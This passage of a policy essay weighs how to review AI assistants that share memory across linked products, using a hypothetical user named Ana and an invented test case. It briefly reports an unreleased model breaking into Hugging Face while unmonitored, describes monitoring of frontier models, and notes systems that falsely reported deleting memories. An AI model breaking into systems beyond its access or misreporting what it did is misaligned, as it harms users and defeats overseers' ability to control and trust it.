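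The usual review schedule also makes links between products easy to miss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups safeguards under headings for research, internal use and external release. ChatGPT's model has already been released externally by the time a team decides to connect it to something new.

These omissions could spread into law if legislators base their idea of what needs review on the companies' frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

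### The case against separate approval

Companies already review new products for privacy and security, and the GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. A second committee might repeat the same questions. The existing reviews could cover the three triggers more cheaply than a new process. But a privacy reviewer might not think to check whether the linked assistant flatters Ana more, or whether she trusts it with a task it does badly. The existing reviews would need to add those questions and include someone able to judge the answers.

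A second objection is that the proposal attributes harms to the persona that come from memory or the model. FPF treats a system's personality and its use of personal data as separate sources of risk, and most of the measured harms in earlier sections involve memory. In the staged job interview, a familiar character without the memory added almost nothing to people's trust. A product that shares only the name and voice therefore needs a much shorter check. The company could test whether users wrongly assume the assistant remembers them, and whether it stays as honest under the new product's instructions.

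Reviews also delay features that people want. In ITIF's report, its president, Daniel Castro, argues that policymakers should "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself". He gives the example of Meta, which paused its AI launch in Europe in June 2024 after a request from the Irish regulator. Meta AI arrived in the EU about nine months later. That dispute was not about linking products, but nine months is a long wait for a feature that may turn out to be harmless.

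Castro also thinks people tend to overestimate the privacy risks of new technology. In the 2000s, campaigners called the radio tags in shop goods "spy chips" and predicted mass tracking. The tags ended up being used mostly for things like toll collection, hotel keys and stock control. Bogen draws the opposite lesson from social media, where she believes personalization led to widespread manipulation and discrimination. Each has chosen a precedent that suits their argument, and we can't predict from either how often a linked assistant will fail.

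The two sides disagree most over whether it is enough to deal with harm after it happens. Castro accepts that companies should answer for assistants that expose sensitive data or exploit vulnerable people. Holding companies responsible afterward could work for the email to Ana's manager, because she could find it in her sent mail and complain. It would work less well for advice that a memory had silently shaped, because she would not know she had reason to complain, and a court would have little evidence. Advance review is most useful for this second kind of harm.

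Finally, the rule could distort competition. If a company has *n* products and reviews every pair, the number of reviews is:

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

If every pair of products needs a review, four products need 6 reviews and twelve need 66. A company with only a chat app would need none, even if it stored just as many secrets. The first trigger reduces that company's advantage because it applies to memory within a single product. A company with many products could also review each one as it joined the shared memory, so twelve products would need 11 reviews instead of 66.

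ITIF has the opposite worry, that compliance costs protect large companies from small ones. It cites studies that found less venture capital for European technology start-ups after the GDPR took effect, and more market power for platforms with many registered users. Those studies examined a law that covers nearly every business, so they don't show what would happen under a rule that covered only linked assistants and could exempt companies with few users.

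### Comparing the options

A company or regulator could choose among several safeguards, or combine them.

| Option | What it would catch | What it could miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger list | Risky changes, before release | Changes that nobody listed | Staff time and delay |
| Separate memory by default | Most leaks between products | Misplaced trust in a familiar character | Users repeat themselves |
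| Consent at each new link | Links that users know they don't want | Harms that users can't foresee | Frequent requests |
| Staged release with monitoring | Visible failures in real use | Influence that nobody notices | Harm to the first users |
| Outside audit | Problems the company overlooked | Anything outside the agreed scope | Access, money and time |
| Right to a fresh start | Continuing effects of old memories | Harm already done | Loss of useful memories |

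A trigger list does not depend on anyone first judging a change dangerous. That judgment can be wrong, as OpenAI found in 2026 when an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. With a fixed list, linking a messaging app to office software would need a review even if everyone on the team thought it was harmless.

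Separate memory is the simplest protection for Ana, and Microsoft already uses it between work and personal accounts. But it doesn't help when one product mixes settings, such as a chat app where she discusses both her health and her job.

Asking Ana for consent gives her a say, but her four products form six pairs, so she might face twelve requests if each direction of sharing needed its own. ITIF argues that constant requests reduce people's practical control because they make software tiresome to use. People may also start to agree without reading the requests. Stanford HAI leaves open whether permission should cover a subject, a purpose, a role or a single session. For Ana, a choice such as "share my writing preferences but not my health" would be more useful than "connect your apps". She still could not judge the risk unless the company told her how often the link had failed in tests.

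In a staged release, a company gives the feature to a small group first and watches for problems. Suppose that in the first month the link would reveal a health detail to a colleague for 1% of users, and that one in ten of those affected would report it. In a release to 1,000 users, about ten would be affected, and there would be roughly a 37% chance that nobody reported it. With 10,000 users, the company would almost certainly receive a report, but about 100 people would have been affected.

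Software could look for failures without waiting for reports. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models checks every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to computing costs. It looks for dangerous activity, not misplaced health details, so a tool for Ana's case might cost much less. But an alert after 30 minutes would be too late to stop an email, and the software would have to read private conversations to find the misplaced details.

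Outside audits already exist. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had access to private company data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

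That review shows that an auditor can disagree with a company in public, but it has limits as a template. It covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR published it on 5 November, nearly four months later. Anthropic could remove private information from it, though METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Such an audit would take too long to be used for approving each new link, but an auditor could examine a sample of a company's past decisions once a year.

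A right to a fresh start would let Ana use the assistant in a new product with an empty memory, or erase its memory in every product, without losing her accounts. This right depends on deletion working. Bogen writes that when her team tested memory controls, some systems reported removing a memory but later turned out to still have it. A reader could not reproduce this in ChatGPT, so the problem may vary between systems or versions. Before release, a reviewer could require the company to demonstrate deletion in every linked product. For someone who has become too attached to the character, the right might also need to include a different name and voice.

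Keeping each product's memory separate would work well with a short list of changes that require review. Memory would stay in the product where the user created it, and the company would need a review only to connect that memory to something else. This would prevent many leaks without asking the user for anything, and most product updates would not need review.

### Who could stop a release?

OpenAI already has a chain of approval for its most dangerous models. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, but the reasons were a model's hacking ability and the Hugging Face breach, not memory.

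A company could use a similar chain for linked products. The team that wants the link would propose it, and a reviewer who does not report to that team could refuse it. Senior management could overrule the reviewer, but would have to record its reasons and inform the board committee. Without that record, management might treat a refusal as little more than advice.

All of these people work for the company or sit on its board, which is a weakness for the reasons Bogen gives. An outside auditor can publish its objections but usually can't stop a release. A regulator sometimes can, if the link breaks an existing law. Employers could also refuse the link for their staff's work accounts, and Ana could refuse it for herself.

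Anthropic suggests that independent bodies should eventually decide whether AI developers' safety arguments about catastrophic risk are good enough. Requiring this for every shopping or office feature would be expensive. A company could reserve outside approval for links that involve health data, children or an employer, and handle the rest internally.

### The proposal to link Ana's messages and office software

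Suppose the maker of Ana's assistant uses a trigger list. The office team proposes letting its assistant read memories from the messaging app, so that users don't have to explain their preferences again. The proposal needs approval because it links a new product, even though the model will stay the same.

The reviewer first asks what information would pass through the link and who might see it. The messaging memory includes details about users' health, family quarrels and money. The office assistant writes to managers and clients, and employers control the accounts. The reviewer therefore orders a full test and decides in advance that the share of users who have a health detail reach a colleague in a year must be below 1%.

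The team simulates a year of use for 300 invented people, with and without the link. (The results are also invented.) With the link, health details from the messaging app reach a colleague for 12 people (4%), compared with none without it. The link also noticeably improves the help that 90 people receive, mostly because the assistant knows how they like documents written. The reviewer refuses the proposal but invites the team to narrow it.

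In April, the team returns with a version that shares only writing preferences. It fails for four people, because some memories combine a preference with a private reason. Ana's might read "Prefers short presentations because of panic attacks". The team changes the software to pass on the preference without the reason, and tests it on 300 new histories to check that the fix doesn't work only on the old ones. This time there are no leaks, which is just enough evidence to support the 1% limit. About 75 people still get better help.

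The head of the office team appeals to senior management for the full link, arguing that a rival already offers one. Management declines and informs the board committee. The reviewer approves the narrow version in May, on several conditions. The link must be off until the user turns it on, and employers must be able to block it. The first release can reach at most 10,000 people. Turning the link off must erase whatever the office assistant has copied.

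The character's familiar name and manner could mislead Ana about what the assistant remembers and whose account she is using, so the last condition is that the office app must tell her which memories it can read and who controls the account. The company doesn't know whether people will notice these details, so it must also ask some of the first users what information they think the assistant has.

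Ana turns the link on in June. The office assistant suggests a shorter presentation. When she asks it to move Thursday's talk, its email to her manager proposes a new date and gives no reason. Unless she tells it why, it doesn't suggest a pause for breath halfway through, which she might have liked. In July, another team asks to add the car, where a colleague may be sitting beside her. The approval for the office software doesn't cover the car, so the company has to make a new decision.
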